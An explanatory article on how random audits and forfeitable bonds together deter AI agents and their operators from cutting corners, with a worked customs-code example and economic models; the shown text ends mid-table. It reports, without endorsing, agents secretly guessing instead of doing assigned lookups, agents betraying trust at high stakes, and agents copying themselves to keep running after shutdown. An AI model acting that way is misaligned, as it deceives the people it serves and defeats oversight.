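# Audits and Stake-Based Bonds for Governing AI Agents: How the Two Mechanisms Interact

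## What audits and bonds are, and why both are proposed for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans a task, acts through software tools, looks at the result and repeats the cycle until it finishes. Agents write code, answer customers and make purchases, and more and more of them work for people who neither built them nor run them. As with other hired work, these people want the job done properly, but someone on the other side may gain by doing it badly. Audits and bonds are two old remedies for this problem. An audit is an inspection of an agent's conduct that ends in a finding. A bond, or stake, is money that someone posts in advance and forfeits if the audit finds a violation. Some designers of markets for agents now propose using the two together. How much each adds to the other depends on who audits, how often, and whose money is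 at risk.

### One job, from deposit to finding

Suppose an importer needs customs codes for 2,000 products and hires an AI agent through an online marketplace. The small software firm that runs the agent is the operator. The importer is the principal, which in economics means the party whose interests the agent should serve. (Usage varies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, use "principal" for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, which on a marketplace may well be the operator.) The agent is supposed to look up every product in the official tariff database. If it instead guessed most of the codes from the product names, the operator would save $50 in lookup fees and computing time, and the delivered list would look much the same.

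Before the agent may take the job, the operator deposits a bond of $500. The importer deposits the price of the work. A third party holds both sums in escrow until some condition is met. The operator receives the price when the work is accepted. The bond is the operator's own money, and the operator gets it back unless an audit goes badly.

The agent delivers its list. The marketplace audits one job in ten, chosen at random, at a cost of $50 per audit. An inspector reads the agent's log of database queries and looks up a sample of the codes again. If the log shows 2,000 lookups and the sampled codes match, the operator gets its $500 bond back. If the log shows only 90 lookups, the inspector reports a violation and the marketplace keeps some or all of the bond, which is called slashing. If a job isn't audited, the operator gets the bond back regardless of what the agent did. Whether the bond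 makes guessing unprofitable therefore depends on both its size and the chance of an adverse finding.

In this example the marketplace both holds the money and decides what happens to it. Many designs separate the two roles. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that an agent deposit its bond in escrow before accepting any high-consequence task. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when coded conditions hold, would run the escrow. If an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to an insurance pool or to the injured party.

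The contract can keep the money safe, but it cannot determine which customs codes are guesses, so somebody has to supply the verdict. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for agent economies, describes several ways to do this. An evaluator may assess the work against the agreed requirements, a jury may decide, with jurors drawn in proportion to the stake they have put up, or a claim may stand unless a challenger contests it in time. Where the slashed money goes also matters, because an importer who would receive it has a reason to allege guessing.

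### Neighbouring arrangements

A fine could take the same $500 from the operator, but the authority would then have to find the operator and collect the money. With a bond, someone else already holds the money, but honest operators must have $500 locked up too.

Unlike a bond, insurance is mainly meant to compensate the victim from a pool. The insured operator pays its premium whether or not its agent guesses, so insurance deters only to the extent that premiums depend on conduct. Legal liability needs no deposit and can reach everything the operator owns, but a court must first establish fault and harm. Reputation deters through the loss of future business and ties up no capital. It works poorly on an agent or operator that expects no future business worth having, whereas a bond applies to the last job as much as to the first. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an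 agent builds up trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest.

An audit examines some of an agent's conduct, usually afterwards, and reaches a conclusion about it, whereas continuous monitoring checks the agent while it works and can stop it partway through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, listing tamper-evident logs of an agent's actions under "auditability" and constant checks against a behavioural baseline, with containment when the agent drifts from it, under "runtime assurance". In practice, both can use the same log, and a monitoring alarm is a good reason to open an audit.

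An audit of the company that built the underlying model is further removed from the agent's actions. It examines the developer's safety and security practices, so even an excellent audit cannot establish whether one agent looked up 2,000 codes on a particular afternoon. The operator may also have given the model tools and instructions that the developer never saw.

### Why ordinary sanctions fit agents badly

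Ordinary sanctions work best on someone whom the authorities can find again and who has something to lose, and AI agents often meet neither condition. Reid and colleagues point out that one specification can run as many instances at once, each behaving as a distinct entity. If the authorities ban one, the operator can start another. Without a common identity system, an agent can also cheat and then return under a new name. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers counted more than 1.5 million agents but could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or nearly ninety accounts per identified person. Most accounts had no obvious human to hold accountable, though this does not mean that each identified person ran ninety agents.

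An agent also may not own anything. Current legal doctrine directs a claim to a principal who bears obligations, so there is no one to claim against if an agent outlives that principal or was set up to act on its own behalf. Reid and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and keep running after the organisation that deployed them believes it has shut them down. Deploying organisations can cap spending and resources, but that threat is at the limit of what they can govern.

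Speed makes the trouble worse. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, observe that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so human oversight in real time will often be impossible and guardrails must be in place beforehand. A lawsuit arrives months later. A bond is one such guardrail: whatever name the agent uses tomorrow, today's deposit stays behind. (It does less about the fresh start itself, since the operator may be able to post a new bond under a new identity.)

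In most cases the bond deters the operator, who puts up the money and bears the loss. An agent may cut corners at runtime without the operator's request or knowledge, because the model interpreted its instructions in an unexpected way. The bond does not directly change the model's behavior, but it gives the operator a reason to choose a better agent, test it on customs codes before deploying it, and restrict what it can do. An operator that could do none of these things would occasionally lose its deposit, and the importer would still get guessed codes.

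### What recent proposals ask for

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes an economy in which agents routinely hire one another. In one scenario, a robot pays a second robot to carry out a task nearby, and the second robot pays an online agent for information about whether the price is fair. A customer's own experience is least useful as a check on contracts like these, because they are small, numerous, and between parties that may never deal with each other again. Tomašev and colleagues expect such an economy to arise largely by accident and to be closely connected to the human one. They argue for designing it deliberately instead, with accountability infrastructure that includes verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that a counterparty can check.

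*Distributional AGI Safety* is more specific. It proposes logging agents' actions and decisions, with the key parameters behind them, in a ledger that participants can add to but not delete from. The record should let an overseer trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that started it. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would carry a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The paper also proposes bonds, partly to deter collusion, and the market could freeze an agent's stake as soon as the agent breached trust.

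The proposal rests on defence in depth, the idea that many imperfect safeguards together protect well if their failures are largely uncorrelated. It is doubtful that audits and bonds meet this condition, because the overseer's finding triggers forfeiture. When the overseer misses a violation, the bond fails too, so a market with both does not have two independent layers of protection. Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want the AI judges that rule on contracts to come from independent bodies, undergo strict performance assessments, and be protected against manipulation.

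The Australian report relies much more on audits than on collateral. For agents from several organisations working under agreed rules, Reid and colleagues propose a shared audit trail. It would link each organisation's logs through a common identity system, and every participant would sign the record of what its agents did. The report notes that a signature commits the signer to that record but does not prove that the action took place. Its glossary of controls lists audit infrastructure and reputation systems but not bonds. The closest it comes to bonds is recommending "commitment devices", such as smart contracts, that let agents make enforceable promises. In open environments, where no one can force others to join, Reid and colleagues consider even the identity layer still unbuilt.

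More than 100 experts from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore document, and they take a similar view. Casper and colleagues find the strongest convergence around attribution, which means establishing which agent acted and for whom. So far, tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature than those for attribution, and monitoring mostly happens within individual systems. A bond requires all of these capabilities because the market has to know whose agent acted, find out what it did, and then take the money.

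### What exists in practice

Staking is already in use, but dependable verdicts on work are much rarer. The 12 systems and standards that Sun and colleagues examined include Olas, which runs a registry of bonded services, and Bittensor, a network in which participants with money at stake score the work. None of the 12 fully guarantees that it will not accept work that fails the agreed requirements. Seven offer this guarantee only under additional assumptions about trust or resources, and five do not offer it at all. Some of those five only authorise payments and were not designed to judge work, so the count is slightly unfair to them.

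Sun and colleagues also tested ERC-8183, a draft standard for escrowed jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. The standard lets the client select the evaluator, who need not post a bond. When approval was at the evaluator's discretion, the escrow paid for all 12 submissions that did not meet the requirements and for only eight of the 16 that did. Replacing discretion with an objective check stopped the 12 wrongful payments, but eight good submissions still went unpaid because the provider could not start the check. Once the provider could start it, the escrow paid for all 16. The researchers built these cases to provoke failures, so the results show where the design is weak but don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. The tasks involved document fingerprints, which a computer can verify exactly. An importer's customs codes would be harder to check, and a literary translation harder still.

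For work that calls for judgement, the survey had language models rate answers that people had already scored for helpfulness. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 answers that fell below the threshold and withheld approval from 19 of the 48 that met it. Sun and colleagues then passed the verdicts of 14 models and two committees through a real escrow contract, and all 3,840 settlements followed the verdicts they received. These escrows held payments rather than bonds, but a bond contract that followed verdicts in the same way would also slash a bond on a wrong verdict.

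Records also lack detail. The survey covered public feedback on the first 10,000 agents in an Ethereum identity registry, and the researchers managed to read 219 documents. The fields they searched did not show which task or job any of the documents concerned. An auditor starting from such a record would not know which work to inspect.

Larger deposits do not fill these gaps. Sun and colleagues consider evaluators who post bonds themselves, and find that the bond deters bribery only to the extent that someone can prove a verdict false and enforce the penalty. Raising the stake does not show how likely that is, and for subjective tasks there may be no evidence that could show it.

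### Three ways the two can interact

Audits and bonds are complements when strengthening one increases the effect of the other. An operator has little reason to worry about the inspector's report if it has nothing on deposit, or about losing a $500 deposit if no inspector ever comes. They are substitutes when the marketplace can use more of one and less of the other and still get the same compliance. With a larger bond, for example, it might audit one job in twenty and see no more guessing than before. Audits and bonds can be both complements and substitutes in the same marketplace, because the first term describes how much each tool achieves and the second describes how much of each the marketplace needs.

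The two mechanisms conflict when strengthening one reduces the use or effect of the other, so that compliance does not rise or even falls. Suppose the marketplace raises the bond to $5,000 and the guessing stops. After a year of clean findings, the manager decides inspections are no longer worth paying for and cuts the audit budget to zero. Operators who notice can go back to guessing without risking their $5,000.

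## How audit probability and bond size combine to deter violations

In the customs example, the gain from a violation, g, is the $50 that guessing saves, the audit probability p is 0.1, and the bond S is $500. Suppose for now that the marketplace takes the whole bond when it finds guessing, and that audits are accurate: an audit of a guessed list always uncovers the guessing, and an audit of an honest list never reports any. An operator that guesses on every job then loses $500 on one job in ten, or $50 per job on average, which is exactly what it saves. Guessing brings no profit as long as

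pS ≥ g.

This inequality is the deterrence condition. When the two sides are equal the operator is indifferent, and the usual convention is that an indifferent operator stays honest. (A careful marketplace would ask for slightly more than $500.)

The condition takes this form if the operator keeps its $50 even after an adverse finding. Sometimes the marketplace can take the gain back as well, for instance by billing the operator for the lookups that its agent skipped. Guessing then pays off only when no audit comes, so the average gain is (1 − p)g rather than g. Guessing brings no profit if pS ≥ (1 − p)g, which rearranges to

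p(S + g) ≥ g.

If the marketplace audits one job in ten, recovering the $50 gain lowers the necessary bond only slightly, from $500 to $450, because the recovered money works like an addition to the bond. If it audited every second job, recovering the gain would halve the necessary bond, from $100 to $50.

### From fines to bonds

Both inequalities come from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) treated offending as an ordinary choice in which a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than spending the same time and resources elsewhere. Someone who earns Y from an offence keeps it even if convicted, but then pays a fine f. If the probability of conviction is p, the offender ends up with Y − pf on average. If a bond S replaces the fine, and g is how much more the offence pays than honest work, deterrence requires pS ≥ g.

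Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied enforcers, such as police officers and auditors, whom offenders may try to bribe. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their model. An officer earns more than they could elsewhere. If an inspection uncovers a bribe, the officer loses the bribe, the job and the extra pay that came with it. Honesty is worthwhile if the extra pay is at least (1 − p)/p times the bribe, where p is the probability of detection. For a bribe of $50 and a detection rate of one in ten, this comes to $450, the same as the bond when the marketplace recovers the gain.

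Extra pay on this scale is a windfall for whoever gets the job. Becker and Stigler therefore suggested selling the job for the value of the premium. The officer pays this fee at the start, earns it back through the salary, and forfeits the rest if dismissed, so the fee acts as a bond. Rasmusen (1992) calls this the bonding model and contrasts it with another reason good pay might keep people honest, that a richer worker has less desire for additional money. Only the threat of loss applies to AI agents, since a deposit doesn't make the operator richer.

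### The premises behind the inequality

Deterrence requires someone who responds to expected losses. Becker noted that his approach needs neither perfect knowledge nor rapid calculation, and in the customs example the operator is a firm that can do the multiplication. Training can also build a similar response into a model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions while a second model decides whether to have the answers checked. The first model's deterrence margin is the audit probability times the gap between the reward for a good answer and the penalty for a bad one, minus any extra reward the model gets from a persuasive but wrong answer. A positive margin, equivalent to pS > g, favours good answers. The paper calls a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour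 more likely, without implying that the model reasons about rewards. This incentive works only while training continues, whereas a bond acts on the operator.

The inequality also assumes that the operator is neutral towards risk, so that losing $50 on average is as bad as losing $50 for certain. A cautious firm might instead have $2,000 in wealth and utility that rises with the logarithm of that wealth. With one audit in ten and a $500 bond, guessing is as bad for this firm as a certain loss of about $6.50, so the bond is a little larger than it needs to be. With one audit in twenty and a $1,000 bond, the average loss is the same, but guessing is as bad as a certain loss of about $17. Becker proved more generally that a given percentage increase in the penalty deters cautious people more than the same percentage increase in the probability of conviction, and that the reverse holds for people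 who like risk. He cited estimates for seven American felonies in which the probability usually had the larger effect, and inferred that the offenders liked risk. The offenders included robbers and car thieves, so the result may not apply to software firms.

The operator must also know p, or at least believe it. If the marketplace audits one job in ten but operators think it audits one in twenty, they expect to lose only $25 by guessing, so they guess. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), a lender or admissions office commits to its audit rates and announces them before anyone applies. The paper treats concealed audits as a departure from this benchmark. Applicants then respond to their own estimate of the rate, and if that estimate is too low, the institution gets less deterrence than it would if they knew the actual rate. Announcing a rate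 is useful only if the marketplace then audits at that rate.

An audit does not always lead to a penalty. Olken's lecture describes his experiment in Indonesian villages that were building roads. In some villages, the experiment raised the probability of a central government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent, and officials there knew this before construction began. About 28 percent of spending on the roads went missing in the comparison villages and 19 percent in the audited ones, so most of the theft continued even when an audit was certain. Olken doubts that dishonest auditors are the main reason, because their scores were correlated with those of an independent engineering team. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural lapses such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft and rarely justify a punishment. In terms of the deterrence condition,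 the audit probability was 1, but the chance of a serious penalty was far lower. Audited villages also gave more of the work to officials' relatives, and the auditors did not check who had been hired.

Finally, the marketplace must be able to collect the bond, and the bond must cover only one job at a time. If the contract allows the marketplace to slash only half of a $500 deposit, S in the inequality is $250. An operator whose single $500 deposit covers a hundred simultaneous jobs can save $5,000 by guessing on all of them and lose at most $500.

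### Why audits and bonds are complements and substitutes at once

The expected penalty is the audit probability multiplied by the bond. Audits and bonds are therefore complements, in the sense that increasing one adds more to the expected penalty when the other is larger. Raising the audit rate by one percentage point adds $5 to the expected penalty when the bond is $500, $1 when it is $100, and nothing when there is no bond. Adding $100 to the bond raises the expected penalty by $10 if the marketplace audits one job in ten, and by $1 if it audits one in a hundred.

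Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give an example in which an applicant can either earn a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or misreport assets, at a cost of 0.2 plus the risk of detection. Acceptance is worth 1, and a caught applicant loses it and pays a penalty of 1, so 2 is at stake. At an audit rate of 5 percent, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. At 40 percent it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Without the penalty, an audit rate of 30 percent would raise the expected cost of misreporting only to 0.5, and the applicant would still cheat. With the penalty it is 0.8, which is enough to deter cheating, but at an audit rate of 5 percent the applicant cheats with or without the penalty.

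The marketplace, however, needs an expected penalty of only $50, not the largest possible one. Any combination with pS = 50 achieves this. At this fixed penalty, audits and bonds are substitutes, since more auditing permits a smaller bond. A marketplace that audits one job in five needs a $250 bond, and one that audits every job needs a $50 bond.

Each additional percentage point of auditing reduces the required bond by less as the audit rate rises. Raising the rate from 10 to 11 percent lets the marketplace reduce the bond by about $45, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent reduces it by only about $2. Extra auditing is therefore more effective at shrinking a very large bond than one that is already small.

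### The cheapest combination

To choose among these combinations, the marketplace has to compare their costs. One audit costs c, so auditing with probability p costs cp per job on average. A bond has a cost even if the operator never forfeits it, because the operator could have used the money elsewhere. Let r be the cost per job of keeping one dollar locked up. If money costs 12 percent a year and the marketplace holds the deposit for a month, then r = 0.01 and a $500 bond costs $5 per job. The marketplace must minimize cp + rS while keeping pS = g.

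Replacing S with g/p turns the total cost into cp + rg/p. The audit bill rises with p and the cost of the bond falls. The total is lowest where its derivative, c − rg/p², equals zero, so the cheapest combination is

p = √(rg/c) and S = √(cg/r),

and the total cost is 2√(crg), half of it for audits and half for the bond. In the customs example, g = 50, c = 50 and r = 0.01. The formulas then give p = 0.1 and S = 500, at a cost of $10 per job. Other combinations deter guessing just as well but cost more.

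| Audit probability p | Bond S | Cost of audits | Cost of the bond | Total per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $2,500 | $1.00 | $25.00 | $26.00 |
| 0.05 | $1,000 | $2.50 | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| 0.10 | $500 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.20 | $250 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 0.50 | $100 | $25.00 | $1.00 | $26.00 |
| 1.00 | $50 | $50.00 | $0.50 | $50.50 |

A marketplace that audits at double or half the best rate, and adjusts the bond accordingly, pays only a quarter more than it would with the best combination of audit rate and bond size. Auditing every job costs five times as much as that combination.

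These numbers form the base case, which also assumes that an honest job yields a surplus, w, of $10 before the cost of the bond. The bond costs the operator $5 of that surplus. If the operator also had to pay for the audits, nothing would be left to make honest work worthwhile. When the marketplace can recover the $50 gain from a guessing operator, the best audit rate is still one in ten, but the bond falls to $450 and the total cost to $9.50.

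The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that a rarer punishment should be harsher. Becker agreed for cases where someone else has already fixed the probability, but argued that when society chooses both probability and severity, the two often rise together. In his data on the seven felonies, the more serious crimes had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms. For audits and bonds, the formulas show that the answer depends on what has changed. If an audit becomes four times as expensive, the marketplace should halve its audit rate to one job in twenty and double the bond to $1,000, as Bentham would expect. If the gain from guessing becomes four times as large, it should double both, to one audit in five jobs and a bond of $1,000.

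### Becker's extreme result

If locking up money cost almost nothing, the least expensive combination would be a very large bond and very few audits. With r at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the best combination is to audit one job in a hundred and require a $5,000 bond, for a total cost of $1 per job. With r at 0.000001, it is to audit one job in a thousand and require a $50,000 bond, for a total cost of $0.10 per job.

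Becker concluded that the best policy for fines pushes the probability of conviction towards zero and the fine towards infinity. He added up three losses to society: the net harm from offences, the cost of police and courts, and the cost of the punishments themselves. Prisons are expensive, but a fine only moves money from one person to another, so he set its social cost at about zero. Halving the probability of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged. If offenders are risk-neutral, the number of offences also stays the same, but policing costs less, and the step can be repeated indefinitely for further savings. Risk-averse offenders strengthen the case because the larger fine deters them more.

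Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, derived the same result for bonds. In their model, a worker posts a bond and can either work or shirk. The employer can spend money on monitoring, but ordinary management catches some shirkers anyway. The most profitable policy is to spend nothing on monitoring, pay the going wage, and demand a bond large enough that the chance of being caught this way deters shirking. If that chance were 1 percent and shirking were worth $50 to the worker, the bond would have to be $5,000. The model does not count the bond as a cost to the employer, so the employer has no reason to avoid a larger one.

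Unlike a fine, a real bond costs honest operators money on every job. That is enough to keep the best audit rate above zero, even if one accepts the rest of Becker's argument. This cost also depends on how long the deposit is held. The marketplace has to keep the deposit until it has had time to audit, which may take far longer than the few minutes an agent may need to finish its list of customs codes. If the marketplace could release the deposit within the hour, r would be tiny and large bonds would be cheap.

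Dickens and colleagues noticed that employers monitor more and rely less on severe penalties than the model predicts. About 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and businesses spent roughly $12 billion a year on security. Firms looked at every expense claim, at least briefly, when they could have checked a few and punished cheats severely. They rarely required workers to post bonds in advance. The constitutional limits that restrain governments don't bind employers, so those limits can't explain why employers depart from the model.

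There are several explanations, and they do not all apply equally well to AI agents. The simplest is that people cannot post money they do not have. Becker himself pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, in which case raising the penalty makes it less likely that anyone is punished. A marketplace inspector who had to take $50,000 from a small firm over $50 of skipped lookups might well look for a reason not to. An automated contract would avoid this problem, but many markets will still want a person to make or review the finding.

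Becker also considered that society may dislike treating people who did the same thing very differently. One measure of this inequality is the standard deviation of the penalty divided by its average, which equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability that a violator is caught. It is 3 when the authorities catch one violator in ten and almost 10 when they catch one in a hundred. It is an open question whether this inequality would matter to people in a market for software, though operators who lost their deposits would certainly complain that other violators kept theirs.

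Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that if the penalty for a small offence is already the maximum, an offender has no reason to stop at a small offence. An operator that will lose its entire deposit for guessing ten codes may as well guess all 2,000. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this problem explains much monitoring, because the contract can make the forfeited share depend on how serious the violation was. Their reply seems right for customs codes, where an auditor can count the guesses. The full bond must then be large enough to deter the worst violation, and the deduction for a lesser violation must still satisfy the deterrence condition for its smaller gain.

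Large bonds raise two more problems for honest operators. Whoever holds the bond may be tempted to find violations that did not happen; Olken makes the same point about governments that sell jobs and then dismiss the buyers without cause. Mistaken findings made in good faith also do more harm as the bond grows. Becker wrote in a later lecture that the state should take the likelihood of punishing innocent people into account. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations chooses the highest penalty the law allows and the least detection that still deters, which they call the "Becker corner". A planner who counts that harm chooses a moderate penalty and more audits. In their main example, a larger gain from cheating leads the planner to audit more but not to raise the penalty. In the base case, a larger gain calls for more of both, because that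 case includes only the cost of locking up money and leaves out mistakes.

Dickens and colleagues favour two explanations for why firms monitor workers heavily instead of relying on large penalties, namely legal restrictions on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh schemes do to workers' morale. Morale is probably less important when the other party is a software firm, but the legal restrictions may matter just as much.

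### When gains differ between operators

So far every operator has gained the same $50 by guessing, so either all of them comply or none do. In practice the gain varies, because some operators pay more for database access and some have larger contracts. Suppose gains are spread evenly between $0 and $100. An operator stays honest if its gain is no more than the expected penalty, pS, so a penalty of $20 in expectation keeps 20 percent of operators honest, and $100 keeps all of them honest.

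A factorial test directly measures whether audits and bonds reinforce each other. Researchers measure compliance at a starting point, then with the audit probability p doubled, with the bond size S doubled, and with both doubled. If the joint effect exceeds the sum of the two separate effects, the interaction is positive and audits and bonds are complements. If it falls short, the interaction is negative and they are substitutes.

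| Starting point | Neither doubled | p doubled | S doubled | Both doubled | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, S = $200 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 60 points | +20 points |
| p = 0.1, S = $500 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 points | 50 points | −50 points |

The two rows differ only in the initial bond; the operators, audits and slashing rule are the same. Starting from a $200 bond, a marketplace that has already doubled its audits raises compliance by 40 percentage points when it also doubles the bond, twice the gain from doubling the bond alone. Starting from $500, doubling either one makes every operator comply, so doubling the other adds nothing. Audits and bonds are complements when the initial bond is below about $333, the level at which a third of operators comply at the outset, and substitutes when it is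 above that. An experimenter's conclusion about how they interact would therefore depend on the starting bond.

When operators' gains from violating are evenly spread, small increases in audit probability p and bond size S stop reinforcing each other only because compliance cannot exceed 100 percent. With other distributions, this can happen well before that ceiling. Suppose most gains are small and a few are very large, following an exponential distribution with an average of $50. Small increases in p and S then reinforce each other as long as the expected penalty pS is below $50, when up to 63 percent of operators comply. Just above $50, each increase weakens the effect of the other, although more than a third of operators still violate. In general, if F(pS) is the share of operators whose gain is at most pS, and f is the density of gains, the interaction for small changes has the same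 sign as f(pS) + pS·f′(pS). It turns negative when the density falls quickly, which means that a somewhat larger penalty would sway few additional operators.

The interaction between p and S also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the first row of the table, doubling either p or S doubles compliance, and doubling both quadruples it, so the interaction is positive in percentage points but absent in ratios. Both scales are valid, but percentage points are the natural choice for a marketplace that pays for each guessed list, because they are proportional to the number of bad lists avoided.

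Some evidence on this pattern comes from people who had a job to lose rather than a deposit. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) studied what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies in 1996 and 1997, treating overpricing as a sign of kickbacks. Prices fell by 15 percent during the first nine months of a crackdown, and were still 10 percent below their earlier level later, when auditing had become less intense. If extra pay works like a bond, it should matter little when audits are intense enough to deter almost everyone on their own, and more when they are moderate. Consistent with this, higher wages for purchasing officers had no clear effect on prices in the most intense phase but lowered them in the later phase, both relative to the period before the crackdown.

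The estimates are less decisive than this summary suggests. In the results that Olken reproduces, an officer who earned 10 percent more than comparable people paid about 1 percent less in the intense phase and 2.4 percent less in the later one, relative to the period before the crackdown. Only the second figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error are large enough that the two figures may not differ from each other. Olken presents the study as possibly convincing and asks for more research. The study also compares phases of a single crackdown in one city, during which hospital managers may have changed their behaviour for reasons unrelated to audits or pay.

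## What limits the size and force of a bond

The base case assumed that every operator has $500 to post, that the money is still in escrow when an auditor finds the guessing, and that losing the money gives someone a reason to change what the agent does. When one of these assumptions fails, the marketplace usually has to audit more often or sooner.

### Operators who cannot post enough

Let W be the most that an operator can post. Deterrence requires pS ≥ g, and S cannot be larger than W, so the audit probability must satisfy

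p ≥ g/W.

If an operator has only $200, the marketplace has to audit one job in four. The audits then cost $12.50 per job and the bond $2, for a total of $14.50 instead of $10. An operator with $50 needs an audit on every job. With $40, even auditing every job fails, because an operator that guesses is sure to lose the $40 but still comes out $10 ahead.

A cap on the bond raises costs most when audits are expensive. If the price of an audit rose from $50 to $200, a marketplace free to set any bond would audit half as often, double the bond and pay $20 per job. With bonds capped at $200, it would have to keep auditing one job in four and pay $52 per job.

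Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how limited wealth affects the behavior of people who might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 behaves as if the liability were $30,000. Such people take up risky activities too readily and may also take too little care, to a degree that depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for every accident, people with very few assets take no care. Under a negligence rule, anyone who took proper care owes nothing. People with enough assets therefore take full care even when they own less than the harm they could do, because care removes their liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

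A marketplace can slash an agent's bond after every customs fine, or only when an inspector also finds that the agent guessed. Suppose the marketplace relies on these fines instead of random audits, and customs fines the importer on 12 percent of guessed lists and 2 percent of properly researched ones. Under the first rule, guessing raises the chance of losing the bond by ten percentage points, so the bond must be at least $500 to offset a $50 gain from guessing. Under the second, an honest operator never loses the bond, and about $417 is enough. The second rule is easier on an operator with little money, but someone has to read the agent's logs after every customs fine.

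The marketplace could also turn away anyone who cannot post $500. Shavell objects that this excludes people who could pay for the harm they cause on average. In his hypothetical example, a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage, but its expected losses are about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude firms willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again finds that such requirements can improve incentives but may exclude parties with few assets.

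*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, calls for a stake of about $376,000 on a high-risk mission worth $100,000. It concludes that only participants with cheap capital, such as institutions and pools of investors, could sensibly take part. By its own figures, however, locking up the money is not very expensive. A slightly smaller stake of $324,000 would cost about $89 a day, or roughly 10 percent a year, and missions last hours or days. Raising the $376,000 looks like the bigger obstacle.

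A small operator can build up its bond from earnings. If it starts with $200 and leaves its $10 surplus from each job in escrow, it has $500 after 30 jobs. The marketplace can audit one job in four at the start and gradually reduce this to one in ten.

Dickens and colleagues argue that lack of cash cannot explain why employers so rarely ask for bonds. If cash were the only obstacle, employers would take whatever new workers could afford, or pay them nothing at first. They consider legal restrictions more important. American and English courts refuse to enforce a contract term that makes one side pay much more than the harm it caused, and a bond large enough to make up for rare audits can easily exceed that harm. Employers can threaten dismissal instead, because courts do not usually regard it as a penalty, even when the worker loses more than the employer did.

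A legal cap on forfeits affects audits in the same way as a lack of money. If a guessed list costs the importer $300 on average and a court would allow no larger forfeit, the marketplace must audit at least one job in six, at a total cost of $11.33. A smart contract would take the bond without a court order, but the operator might still sue to get it back. Dickens and colleagues admit a weakness in their explanation. If employers often ran into this rule, there should be many employment cases about it, but there are few.

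Workers may also hesitate to trust an employer with a large deposit. Giving forfeited bonds to charity does not fully solve this, because the employer can still threaten to make a worker forfeit the bond unless they accept lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this fear is the main limit on bonds at most employers. If it were, large firms with reputations to protect could collect bigger bonds and pay less than other firms, but they pay more. A new marketplace for agents has no such reputation yet, so operators may well refuse to deposit $5,000 with it.

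Monitoring can also have benefits that a bond lacks. *Cleaning House*, a study of 392 restaurants owned by five firms, found that software for detecting staff theft reduced theft and raised productivity. If audits of agents also revealed honest mistakes or wasted database queries, their net cost would be less than $50 and the marketplace would have less reason to require large bonds.

### When locking money up costs too much

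In the base case, the bond costs the operator $5 per job whether its agent looks up the codes or guesses them, so the cost cancels out when the operator compares the two. It no longer cancels out if a cheating operator can abandon its business while an honest one has to keep money locked up for years.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study such a case. An agent's reputation brings in business, and clients entrust the agent with money. In each period the agent either does the work for a fee or steals the money, forfeits its stake and starts again with little business. The stake S is a fixed share of the money entrusted to the agent, r is the cost per period of locking up one dollar, and the fee corresponds to w. The gain from violation, g, is the stolen money minus the fee. The discount factor β is today's value of one dollar received a period from now. The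 model has no audit probability, because the agent always loses its stake when it steals.

An honest agent pays rS in every period, which adds up to rS/(1 − β) in today's money. A thief loses S once. If r is less than 1 − β, keeping the stake locked up forever costs less than losing it, and a larger stake makes theft less tempting for every agent. If r is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. (An operator that discounts the future at exactly the rate its money could earn elsewhere has r = 1 − β. To exceed that, it would have to borrow at a high rate, say, or hold its stake in a risky token.)

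The table below uses a set of values from Gatta and colleagues' simulations. The fee is 10 percent of the money entrusted, a thief can take 99 percent of it, r is 0.075 and β is 0.95. To keep the arithmetic simple, an honest agent's business stays constant, and a thief can start again for free with $10 of business per period, which it steals each time. The rows with a one-in-ten chance of forfeiture add to the original model.

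| Business per period | Stake | Chance that theft costs the stake | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing | More profitable |
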